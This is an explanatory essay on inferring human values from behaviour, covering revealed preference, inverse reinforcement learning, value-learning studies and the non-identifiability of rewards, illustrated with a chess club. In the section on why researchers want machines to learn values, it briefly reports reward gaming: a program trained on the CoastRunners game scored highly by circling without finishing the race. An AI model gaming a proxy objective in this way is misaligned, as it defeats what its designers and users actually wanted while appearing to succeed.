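# Inferring human values from behaviour, and what the inference leaves out

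## Values, choices and practices: what an observer has to go on

What people do is evidence of what they value, and several disciplines have tried to develop methods for using that evidence. Economists infer how a shopper ranks the options from what the shopper buys. Cognitive scientists study how one person works out another's goals from a few movements, and AI researchers write programs that estimate a person's goals from a record of their actions. Philosophers and anthropologists have often doubted how much these methods can reveal. They argue that some of what people value makes sense only to those who take part in it, or only to those who have had the experience.

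Suppose an observer has a complete record of a chess club that meets on Thursday evenings: every move of every game, who came each night, and every payment members made for subscriptions, tournament entries and books. The observer has never played chess and doesn't hear what the members say. One member has come nearly every Thursday for eleven years. She loses about two games in three, and each winter she buys another book on endgames, the last phase of a game, when few pieces remain. The observer wants to know what she values in the club.

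Records like these, of what people do, are behavioural data. What the member might say or write about her own values and experience is testimony. Testimony is a separate category because much of the argument concerns how much the observer could infer without it.

### Four things the observer might want to know

An observer who asks what the members value can slip, without noticing, into the easier question of what they will do next. Will the woman with the endgame books come this Thursday, and will she exchange queens when she is a pawn ahead? A complete answer would be what AI researchers call a policy, a full description of what an agent does in each situation. The word comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. An observer who had the member's whole policy could forecast every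 move and every payment and still have no opinion about why she makes them.

Or the observer might want to know what she prefers. Perhaps she would rather play a slow game than a fast one, and would rather lose to a strong player than beat a beginner. Economists call the ranking of options that a person's choices imply her revealed preference. AI researchers tend to express the same sort of thing as a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number to represent what an agent is trying to get. The reward function is supposed to explain the policy: she plays and pays as she does because that gets her a high total, given what she knows and can manage.

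She may come to the chess club because chess is important to her, because her two closest friends come, or because she promised her father that she would keep it up. If she comes for her friends, she would follow them to a bridge club without much regret. Her attendance alone doesn't show what she values, because it would look the same in each case.

Playing also feels a certain way to her. She might be absorbed in a hard position, or feel a lurch when she sees a mistake just after letting go of the piece. Someone who asks why people love chess is sometimes asking about this experience, and even an accurate list of the members' preferences would not satisfy them.

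### Valuing, wanting and liking

Of these four, valuing most needs a definition. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, describes it as a cluster of attitudes and dispositions. A person who values something normally believes that it is valuable. She is also susceptible to a range of emotions about it, depending on how things go, and experiences them as merited. When she decides what to do, she treats certain facts about it as reasons. So if the club member values chess, she thinks it is worthwhile. A fine combination delights her, a careless loss upsets her, and she feels that both reactions fit what happened. She also takes a tournament in the next town into account when she plans her weekend.

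Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, illustrates the part of the condition about merit with an example from opera. Someone who is saddened by the end of the third act but embarrassed by that sadness does not meet the condition.

Scheffler explains what it is for a person to value something, but leaves open what it is for something to be valuable. An observer can therefore ask whether the members value chess without first settling whether chess is valuable. Scheffler draws this distinction in an interview with Richard Marshall, *Death Afterlife Justice and Value*, where he adds that his account rules out treating valuing as simply a kind of desiring or a kind of believing.

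Valuing is fairly plainly different from wanting. On a wet evening with nothing else to do, a person may want a game of chess without thinking that chess is worthwhile, or that her disappointment is appropriate if she finds the hall locked. Wanting also tends to have a single target, while valuing can have several at once. According to Garthoff, in a review of Scheffler's *Equality and Tradition*, Scheffler names personal projects, relationships with other people and membership of groups as the main things that people value. The woman with the endgame books might value her slow improvement, her friendship with a regular opponent and her place in the club, but the attendance record shows only that she came.

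Liking is harder to separate from valuing, since people who value an activity usually enjoy it too. Scheffler separates them with a thought experiment. Suppose you knew that you would live a normal span, and that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after your death. He thinks few people would dismiss this on the ground that they would not be there to see it. But an event after my death cannot be one of my experiences, so if it matters to me, something other than my own experiences matters to me. Scheffler grants that the prospect distresses me now and that my distress is an experience, but he replies that there would be nothing to be distressed about if the event itself did not matter.

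He also suggests that there is "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. A member who merely enjoys her Thursdays at the club has no reason to care what happens to it once she has stopped going, but a member who values it will care whether it outlives her and may leave it money in her will. That bequest would be one of the few signs of valuing, as opposed to enjoyment, in the observer's accounts, though a sense of obligation or a wish for recognition could also explain it.

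Scheffler concedes that guesses about how people would react to the asteroid story are unreliable and impossible to verify, and he claims to describe only himself and people who share his attitudes. That is enough here, because if some people care about some things in this way, a list of what they enjoy will differ from a list of what they value.

Philosophers dispute one part of the definition, which is whether valuing something requires believing that it is valuable. Scheffler and Kubala agree that a person can believe something is valuable without valuing it, since nobody has the time or emotional capacity to care about everything worth caring about. Kubala argues that a person can also value something without believing it is valuable. His example is Rafael, who thinks professional football is a waste of time but happens to be in Munich during the 2008 European Cup. Rafael starts to watch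 the matches and learn about the players. He is disappointed when Germany loses the final, and he considers his disappointment appropriate. When asked whether following football is a worthy pursuit, he still says no, but Kubala holds that he values football anyway.

A defender of Scheffler could reply that Rafael values the buzz of the tournament, which he does think worthwhile. Kubala suggests watching what Rafael does afterwards. If he keeps following matches once the crowds have left, and cares who wins, then he probably valued football itself all along. Kubala doubts that this test will always work, but behaviour over time can help to settle which of several things a person values. Another defence is that Rafael must believe deep down that football is worthwhile. Kubala finds this weaker, because the only grounds for crediting him with the belief are the feelings and actions it was supposed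 to explain.

Kubala's objection looks sound, at least as a limit on Scheffler's account, because guilty pleasures such as trashy television are common. But it makes little difference to the observer at the chess club. Whether or not valuing chess requires believing that it is valuable, it involves feelings that seem merited and a readiness to treat facts about chess as reasons, and a list of moves and payments contains neither.

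### Why AI researchers want machines to learn values

AI researchers are often in the same position as someone watching the chess club in this way, because they want machines to act on what people value, and people have not managed to write that down.

A familiar problem with written objectives is that they can be met without achieving what people wanted. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, recalls King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. He also describes a program that researchers trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The program scored highly by going round in circles and never finished the race. The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted. Gabriel worries that even an almost correct proxy can lead to disaster when a powerful system pursues it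 to the limit.

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the subject, gives reasons to doubt that people can write better objectives. People are poor at putting their preferences into explicit statements or numbers, they cannot compare enough scenarios in their heads to cover every eventuality, and they struggle to express their values except through concrete examples. Everyone wants a self-driving car to drive safely and smoothly, but that wish does not translate easily into machine language.

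The alternative is value learning, which means having a machine work out what people value from evidence about them instead of giving it a fixed specification. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah (2018) argues that careful thought alone is unlikely to produce a good specification, because small errors can lead to bad results. But machine learning is good at using data to find the right hypothesis among a vast number, so he suggests that it might find the right specification from data about human behaviour. The best-known attempt is inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour.

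How much a machine has to learn depends on what it is for. Paul Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, on the website Arbital, describes a spectrum. At the narrow end, a system learns the subgoals a person is currently pursuing, such as scheduling an appointment. At the ambitious end, it learns the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing them after the person has died and by means the person might never have chosen. At the chess club, a program that pairs opponents of similar strength and books the hall needs only narrow learning, and attendance and results would probably be enough. A program that is to run the club for the next fifty years, after every present member has gone, would need to know what the members thought the club was for, because it would have to decide such things as whether to allow computer assistance or whether to sell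 the building and play online.

Shah defines ambitious value learning by contrast with imitation. A program that copies the members can at best play and organise as well as they do, whereas one that has learned "what humans care about" could do better by the members' own standards. To see whether this is possible even in principle, Shah assumes the program has unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of how they got there, and watch what they do. A reader of the essay objected that someone with different life experiences would be a different person with different values, so no amount of such testing could reveal a single, complete set. Shah replied that this objection, if right, rules out every scheme in which a machine maximises the true human utility function, not only those that learn it from behaviour.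 In the same discussion he said he thought ambitious value learning was difficult and probably the wrong aim.

Christiano is more hopeful about narrow value learning. People with capable assistants can form and carry out very sophisticated plans, so they may need help only with their short-term goals. In the conclusion of *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*, he says that researchers have been too quick to dismiss the narrow approach as irrelevant to controlling very powerful systems. If he is right, much of what the observer cannot find out about the chess club may never matter in practice. The harder cases are those in which a machine must choose for people in circumstances they have not met and cannot supervise.

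### What alignment researchers mean by "values"

Most researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, have not said what values are. McKinlay and colleagues gathered 172 papers, 128 from a database search limited to computer science and 44 from the bibliographies of those papers, and coded 85 in full. Definitions of value alignment were diverse and often shallow, and some papers had none. Authors used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. When they relied on a theory of values, they usually used that of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which has good empirical support and a structure that programmers find easy to implement. Only one person did the coding, which is a weakness of the review. But the reviewers had screened for papers that tried to define value alignment, so the wider literature is unlikely to be more careful.

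In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in. They think this risks reducing complex, culturally situated concepts to choices between two options. Ahmed and colleagues started from an existing critique of the field's reliance on preferences, so they were already looking for this pattern. McKinlay and colleagues started with no categories and noticed much the same thing, which makes the finding easier to believe.

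This looseness matters because the possible meanings call for different evidence. Gabriel notes that "value" can be a placeholder for many things, and he separates six that a machine might follow: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences that their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, and their values. He uses "values" to mean what is good or bad and what ought to be promoted or, in practice, what a person or a society believes about that. These six could all differ for the chess club. The woman with the endgame books reveals a preference for staying until midnight, but going home to sleep might serve her interests better.

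McKinlay and colleagues also report a concern from earlier work on value inference that behaviour alone may not reveal enough about what people value. In one study they reviewed, a program estimated how people ranked their values from their choices and their stated motives. Including the choices made the estimates only slightly better than using stated motives alone. The reviewers suggest that the values behind people's choices may differ from the ones they cite when asked to explain, in which case neither source can simply replace the other.

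### Five positions and three questions

Chess is what philosophers call a practice, a shared and complex activity with its own standards for doing it well. An insider takes part in a practice and accepts its standards. An outsider, like the observer with the records, studies the practice without taking part or accepting its standards. There are five main positions on how much an outsider can find out.

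- Choices reveal values, so that an observer with enough data and a reasonable model of how people decide can work out what they are trying to get.
- The same choices fit many different sets of values, and more data of the same kind will not narrow them down to one.
- Choosing something is different from valuing it, so that even a perfect ranking of the members' options would not establish what they care about, or why.
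- A practice is understood by taking part in it, because it has what the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre calls internal goods, which people can get only by engaging in that practice and learn to recognise in the same way.
- What an activity feels like is closed to observers, however much they record and however well they predict.

Several of these views can be true together, and few people hold any of them without qualification. The people who hold them disagree on three questions. The first is whether an outsider can learn to judge a game as the players do, calling a move elegant or cowardly where they would, without ever playing. The second is how much of what is missing from the record the players could supply by talking about it. The third is whether an observer that never finds out what playing is like will wrong the players when it acts on their behalf.

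## The case that choices reveal values

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers that relied only on what can be observed, which is what they buy at given prices and incomes. Economists had explained purchases by the utility, or satisfaction, that goods give people, but nobody could measure utility. Samuelson treated a shopper's purchase of one basket of goods, when she could have afforded another, as a comparison between the two, and he built his theory from such comparisons.

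The comparisons form a ranking only if they are consistent. Samuelson's condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that a person who buys A when she could have bought B does not, on another occasion, buy B when she could have bought A. Suppose the woman with the endgame books has £30 in October and buys a book instead of entering a tournament at the same price. If she has the same choice in November and enters the tournament, the observer cannot tell which she ranks higher. Her tastes may have changed, or the observer may have described the options too crudely, since a second copy of a book is worth little to someone who owns the first. Longer circles cause the same problem, as when she chooses a book over a tournament, a tournament over a lesson, and a lesson over a book. In 1950 the economist Hendrik Houthakker showed that a consumer whose choices contain no circles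 of any length behaves as if she were following a single ranking.

Amartya Sen later questioned whether such a ranking should be called a preference, but an observer can still use it to predict what she would pick from a new set of options. In practice, a single lapse is enough to break the ranking. It also treats each choice as complete in itself, which suits shopping better than chess. A chess player gives up a pawn now for an attack ten moves later, and a member who spends January reading about rook endings does so to play better in March.

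### Working backwards from actions to rewards

AI researchers and economists both describe choices with later consequences as a Markov decision process, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out in a survey of the two fields. It has a set of states, which are the situations a person can be in, and a set of actions open to her in each. At the club, a state might include who has turned up, how tired she is and how well she plays endings. An action might be to challenge a particular opponent or to buy a book. Each action leads to a new state with some probability. The reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $r(s,a)$, and the person tries to make this sum as large as she can expect it to be:

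$$r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\, r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2)+\dots$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward three evenings away counts about 73% as much ($0.9^3$) as the same reward tonight.

The sum explains how a dull evening with a book can be a good choice. The value of an action is the reward it brings at once plus the discounted rewards she can expect afterwards if she goes on choosing well:

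$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

$P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the largest total she can expect from there. Reading about rook endings may have a negative immediate reward but can still have a high value, because it makes her a better player and so improves her later games.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a person's rewards from a record of her behaviour. The designer usually picks some features that might matter to her, such as the strength of her opponent and the size of the prize, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The program guesses the weights, works out which policy would be best if they were right, and compares that policy with the record. If the person met strong opponents on 80 evenings out of 100, and the guessed weights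 imply only 50, the program raises the weight on strength. It repeats these steps until the predicted policy collects about as much of each feature as the person does. More than one set of weights usually passes this test, so each version of the method adds a rule for choosing among them.

Ng and Russell pointed out that a reward function is often a much shorter description of behaviour than the policy, which is one reason to infer the member's reward function instead of copying her policy directly. A reward function is also more useful in new circumstances. If the club starts a second evening with different opponents, a program with the right weights can work out what she would do, whereas a copy of what she did on Thursdays gives no guidance.

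### Allowing for lapses

Ng and Russell proposed choosing the rewards under which the observed behaviour beats every alternative by the widest margin. This works for a perfect demonstrator, but Rawat and Rust recount the objection Brian Ziebart and colleagues made in 2010 that real behaviour is noisy and sometimes poor, and that the designer's features always miss something the person cared about. For example, if a woman loses two games in three, an observer who assumed she played perfectly would have to conclude that she is often trying to lose.

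Many later methods assume that better actions are more likely, without being certain:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

The probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, and the sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The number $\beta$ (beta), which is zero or more, measures how closely her choices follow the values. At $\beta=0$ she picks at random. As $\beta$ grows, she becomes more likely to take the best action, even when it is only slightly better than the next best.

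Suppose that on each of ten evenings the member chooses between a strong opponent with no prize and a weak opponent with a £20 prize, and that she picks the strong one eight times. Her odds of picking the strong opponent are 4 to 1. Under the formula, the odds between two actions are $\exp(\beta \times \text{the difference in value})$, so $\beta$ times the difference is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The choices determine only this product, so a difference of 1.39 with $\beta = 1$ fits them as well as a difference of 13.9 with $\beta = 0.1$.

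The figure becomes more useful once the choices vary. Suppose she picks each opponent half the time when the prize rises to £50, and every extra pound adds the same amount to the value of the easy game. Then a hard game is worth £50 more to her than an easy one, before any prize. The observer can also predict what she will do when the prize is £35, which nobody has ever offered her. Since £35 is halfway between the two cases, $\beta$ times the difference is half of $\ln 4$, or $\ln 2$, so she should choose the strong opponent two times in three. She might not be able to say what a hard game is worth to her in pounds.

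An observer can use the same formula to weigh one explanation against another. Let "she plays for the game" predict the strong opponent with probability 0.8, and let "she plays for prizes" predict the same choice with probability 0.3. The observer starts with no view and gives each explanation a half. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of what she did, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. After one choice of the strong opponent, "plays for the game" stands at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 0.73. After three it stands at

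$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3+0.3^3}=\frac{0.512}{0.539}\approx 0.95.$$

A more sceptical observer, who began by giving "plays for the game" only one chance in ten, would have reached 0.68 after the same three evenings and would need a few more to become confident. In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir applied this reasoning to whole reward functions. Their program starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and revises those probabilities using the evidence. If there is little evidence, the observer can see that many reward functions remain plausible.

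The update only compares the explanations on the observer's list. She may choose strong opponents because she likes to be seen with them. If that explanation also predicts the choice with probability 0.8, the observer can never distinguish it from love of the game by watching these evenings.

### The same formula in economics and psychology

Economists used this rule well before AI researchers did. Daniel McFadden applied it in the 1970s to single choices between a few options, and Rust extended it in 1987 to sequences of choices, in what economists call dynamic discrete choice models. Rawat and Rust show that, under standard assumptions, these models are mathematically almost the same as the inverse reinforcement learning that Ziebart and colleagues developed from a different starting point.

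The two fields explain the noise differently. Economists assume that the member always takes the option that is best for her, but knows things the observer does not. On the two evenings when she chose the weak opponent, she may have had a headache or wanted to get home early. The observer treats these hidden reasons as random shocks to the value of each option. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, her choices follow the formula exactly, and $\beta$ is one divided by the spread of the shocks. AI researchers tend to treat the randomness either as error or as something the person prefers for its own sake. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about randomness in itself. The economists' explanation is more natural for the choice of an opponent, though error is surely the better description of a blundered rook.

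Economists estimate people's preferences, rather than only summarise past behaviour, because they have to predict the effects of untried policies. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data cannot show directly what a cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham, Rust and others estimated Danish drivers' preferences from the cars they bought and sold, then simulated other tax rates. In the simulation, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue from cars and cut emissions.

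Cognitive scientists use the same mathematics to explain how people understand one another. In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum described this understanding as inverse planning, in which an onlooker uses a rough model of how people plan to work backwards from what someone does to what she probably wants. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. An onlooker who knows that Ben hates anchovies will conclude that he made a mistake.

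Later versions of inverse planning infer beliefs together with goals. When a study can assume the goal, it can infer more about the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe work on professional tennis in which the researchers assumed that servers want to win the game, and used the direction of their serves to infer what they believed about their chances. The researchers concluded that the players' poor choices came from distorted beliefs. Similarly, a member of the chess club who keeps playing a bad opening may want to win and think the opening is good.

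Inverse planning supports the case for inferring values from choices, because it suggests that people learn what others want this way every day and mostly get it right. People have an advantage over a program, however, because they already know a great deal about what others tend to want.

### Altruism in a simulated kitchen

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tested whether inverse reinforcement learning could recover something recognisable as a value from real people's behaviour. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Each participant controlled a chef who made onion soup, and scored ten points for every soup delivered in a 60-second round. A second chef, in the kitchen next door, had to walk much further to get onions. The participant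 could leave an onion for this neighbour on a counter between the kitchens, but doing so took time away from making their own soup. The neighbour was a program, though participants did not know this, and it signalled for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed.

In the first round the Latino participants shared 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and the White participants shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues then cut the recordings into 2,958 short sequences, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when they put it down, and ran inverse reinforcement learning on each group separately. The program represented each moment of the game as 18 numbers, such as the chef's position relative to the stove and whether the other chef had an onion. The reward function learned from the Latino group gave the other chef's having an onion 0.27 times the weight of onions in one's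 own pot, and the one learned from the White group gave it 0.08 times the weight.

These weights carried over to new kitchens. The researchers rearranged the layout in six ways, so that in some kitchens sharing took less effort than cooking and in others it took more, and they gave the programs no further training. In all six, the program that had learned from the Latino participants leaned more towards sharing than the other program.

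A second test of transfer is less persuasive. Oliveira and colleagues put the learned weights into a different problem, in which an agent with a regular income decides at each step whether to give some money to a poorer one. They translated "the other chef has an onion" by hand into "the other agent has the resource". The program with a weight of 0.27 gave more often than the one with 0.08, but that follows almost directly from what the weights mean. Stronger evidence would come from testing whether Latino and White people differ in the same way when they face this choice themselves, which the researchers leave to future work.

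The experiment is also weak evidence about the two cultures. Sharing varied much more within each group than between the group averages, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant only in the first round. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino ones, and the researchers mention gender as another influence on how people played. Participants earned no money for their soups, so they gave up only points by being generous. None of this counts against the method, which had to recover how much the players in each group would give up for someone else, whatever caused the difference. It did so without asking them anything, although the researchers had helped by making the other chef's onions one of the features.

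Helpfulness can also depend on who the partner is. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a similar kitchen, where three simulated chefs work in pairs and some deliberately get in a colleague's way. A chef who blocks the cooking pot may care little about soup or may want to hinder the colleague, so the method tries to infer the chef's own rewards separately from the chef's attitude to that colleague. An observer at the chess club would likewise learn more about a member by watching her play several opponents than by watching her play one.

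### Learning what a value means

The weight of 0.27 applies to an onion in someone else's hands, and people had to make the connection to altruism. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) want programs to learn this connection too. They separate a value's grounding, which is what the value amounts to in a given setting, from how much weight a particular agent gives it, which is part of that agent's value system.

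Their example is a driver who cares about efficiency and sustainability. A short route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, because of the traffic. A motorway route takes a little longer but burns much less fuel, and scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency matters twice as much to her, the totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway. So she takes the motorway, even though it is slower and she cares more about efficiency. An observer who saw only her choice, and not the scores, might easily conclude that she cares more about sustainability.

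The program learns the grounding of each value from pairs of action sequences, each with a number for how much better one sequence serves that value than the other. Behaviour alone would not be enough, because someone who always picks the best of three options never shows how she would rank the other two. The program then uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate each agent's weights from what the agent does.

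One test simulates firefighters in a burning tower block who have to balance professionalism, which means sound and safe practice, against proximity, which means saving as many people as possible at any risk. For an agent that gave these values weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the program estimated 0.201 and 0.800. Across all the simulated firefighters, the learned value systems ordered more than 99% of new pairs of action sequences correctly. In the other test, agents chose routes through part of Shanghai's road network. The program reproduced their routes exactly but got some of the weights wrong, because fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together, so different weights can lead to the same routes.

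These results show that the method works when its assumptions are true, since the researchers built the agents to maximise a weighted sum of values and gave the program their complete policies. The results do not show whether people resemble such agents. The method also relies on the comparisons, which in a real application people would have to supply by judging how well each course of action served professionalism or fairness. Those judgements would be testimony, so on this approach behaviour reveals how much someone cares about a value only after other people have explained what the value is.

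The method also assumes that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues admit that this can fail, since fairness may mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal share of the work to another. A companion paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), keeps the assumption but proposes sorting the members of a society into clusters, each with its own weights and its own recommended policy. Each cluster's weights should predict its members' preferences well, and the clusters should differ clearly from one another, which favours having fewer of them. A chess club, for example, might have one cluster that gives most weight to competition and another that gives most weight to company, and a program that ran the club for the average member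 could easily suit neither.

### Inferring values from other values

However long the observer watches, the members will face choices about only a small part of what they care about. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but has never had the chance to show it by running away from one. Companies such as Spotify can predict tastes from the records of many similar people, but he argues that this method will fail for very personal situations and for events that have never happened.

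His solution starts from how easily people fill such gaps for each other. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight either. He infers this from other things the cousin almost certainly values, such as his health. People value many things for what they lead to, so an observer who knows some of a person's values and beliefs can work out others. If Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine will help, she will value being vaccinated. An observer who sees her get the injection can also infer that she wants to avoid flu.

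In the formula he proposes, the value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic value, $r(o)$, plus the difference it makes to everything else the person cares about:

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \text{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

His simple version of the impact on a single outcome $x$ comes to

$$\text{Impact}(o,x)=\big[V(x)-V(\neg x)\big]\times\big[P(x\mid o)-P(x\mid \neg o)\big],$$

where $\neg$ means "not" and the probabilities are the person's own beliefs. Suppose someone proposes to sell the chess club's building, which has never come up before. The woman with the endgame books puts the difference between keeping and losing her weekly game with a regular opponent at 10. She thinks the game has a 90% chance of surviving if the club stays and a 40% chance if it sells. The effect on that game alone gives the sale a value of −5 for her, and the observer can expect her to vote against it.

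De Font-Reaulx thinks that researchers have missed this because they represent values as a utility function, a list of numbers attached to outcomes. Such a list can show that Miriam values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the first for the sake of the second. A program that learned from her visit to the clinic might infer that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. It would then have no basis for predicting that she would stop getting vaccinated if she became immune.

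De Font-Reaulx's argument greatly extends what an observer can infer from a limited record, and it answers the complaint that nobody could watch a person face every situation that matters. It works best for scorpions and catastrophes, because they threaten things that nearly everyone wants. It helps less with the intrinsic term, $r(o)$. An observer could not predict that a member loves rook endings by reasoning from her interest in health, money and friendship, and would have to watch her or listen to her to find out. De Font-Reaulx also uses "value" loosely, and says that readers may substitute "desire" or "preference". His method extends knowledge of what people want, which falls short of valuing in Scheffler's sense.

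### What an advocate can claim

The best-supported claim for inference from choice is that it predicts behaviour well. Ziebart and colleagues inferred Pittsburgh taxi drivers' preferences from some of their journeys and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a separate set. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of is at Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers choose routes. The resulting recommendations improved the company's measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

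An advocate can also claim that preferences inferred from behaviour will often carry over to similar situations. The strongest evidence comes from field experiments in which economists estimated preferences from the control group alone. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin did this in 2006, and their model accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treated group. A summary of past behaviour could not have done that, because nobody in the data had faced the new conditions. Rawat and Rust warn that such success depends on assumptions about rewards and beliefs that are hard to check. A self-driving car trained on city traffic may drive badly in the country if its designers mistook the effects of city traffic for drivers' preferences.

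Transfer bears on valuing as well as on prediction. For Scheffler, valuing chess includes being ready to treat facts about it as reasons, and this readiness ought to affect many different choices. If the member turns down prizes in favour of hard games, travels to tournaments where she knows nobody, and keeps coming after her friends have left, a reward function that gives weight to chess will fit her choices better than one that gives weight only to company. The observer then has good evidence of one part of valuing, without having seen her feelings or beliefs.

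Choices can also reveal trade-offs that people cannot put into words. The Google Maps data reflect how travellers balance traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery, though few of them could say how many minutes a pleasant view is worth. In a 2021 study that Rawat and Rust cite, programs learned to drive racing cars using a reward that the researchers had written to encourage fast laps. The programs matched the speed of human drivers but handled the car very differently, which suggests that the humans were balancing things that the written reward left out.

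## The case that the same choices fit many sets of values

Suppose the observer finds a reward function that predicts everything the woman with the endgame books does at the club. Many other reward functions would predict it equally well, and some would imply that she has very different tastes. A reward function is identifiable if it is the only one that fits all the observations anyone could make. Researchers have known since the first work on inverse reinforcement learning that behaviour alone is not enough to make a reward function identifiable.

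Part of the ambiguity about a person's values remains even if she always makes the best choice open to her. The rest arises when the observer does not know how well she chooses, and it is much harder to remove.

### Different rewards behind the same choices

A reward function that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour, because if nothing matters to the person being observed, no choice is better than another. The formula for noisy choice, which makes better actions more likely, rules out this reward function, since someone with no preferences would choose at random, but she plainly does not. Doubling every reward also doesn't change her best choices, but this is harmless because it keeps the order of her preferences.

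Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999, is more troublesome. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and change the rewards like this:

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the state that the action leads to. The new rewards can look nothing like the old ones, yet the best action in every state stays the same.

A small version of the chess club example shows why. On a Thursday the member can be at home, in the club's hall or at a board, and in each place she has two options. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The board has a potential of 10, and home, the hall and the end of the evening each have a potential of zero.

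| Place | Option | Leads to | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Stay in | End of evening | 1 | 1 |
| Home | Go to the club | Hall | −1 | −1 |
| Hall | Chat, then leave | End of evening | 2 | 2 |
| Hall | Sit down to a game | Board | 0 | 9 |
| Board | Resign at once | End of evening | 0 | −10 |
| Board | Play the game out | End of evening | 5 | −5 |

With the original rewards, playing a game out is worth 5, so sitting down is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which beats 2 for a chat. Going to the club is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 3.05, which beats 1 for a night in. So she goes out, sits down and plays.

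With the shaped rewards, both options at the board have negative values, but playing on (−5) is still better than resigning (−10). Sitting down is worth 9 + 0.9 × (−5) = 4.5 and the trip is worth 3.05, both as before, so she makes the same choices. The extra 9 she gets for sitting down cancels the 10 she loses one step later, because that loss is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9. In general, shaping lowers the total value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so it cannot change their order. It does not change the odds of her lapses either, since the odds in the noisy formula depend only on differences in value.

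Under the original rewards she enjoys a game of chess, while under the shaped ones she loves taking her seat and is then miserable until she can go home. Watching her for another eleven years of ordinary Thursdays would not help the observer choose between them, because both sets of rewards lead to the same choices.

Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which the observer sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that she chooses it. If she picks the strong opponent eight times in ten, strong opponents get $\ln 0.8 = -0.22$ and weak ones get $\ln 0.2 = -1.61$. These rewards reproduce her choices perfectly, but they make the future worth nothing in every state, because they count everything she expects to gain later as immediate reward. She would appear to read about rook endings for its own sake, and the observer would never learn that she does it to play better.

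The two reward functions can predict different choices when the consequences of an action change. Suppose that one Thursday the heating has failed, and she knows that the caretaker will send people home as soon as they sit down. Her choice that day would be enough to tell the two functions apart. With the original rewards, sitting down is now worth nothing, so the best she can do at the club is chat. The trip is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, and she stays in. With the shaped rewards, sitting down still brings 9 and the trip is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, so she crosses town to sit at a board for a moment.

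Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2021. According to Rawat and Rust, observing the same person in two environments identifies her rewards up to a constant, if her actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. An experimenter can set up two such environments, but someone with only the club's records has to rely on a chance event, such as the heating breaking.

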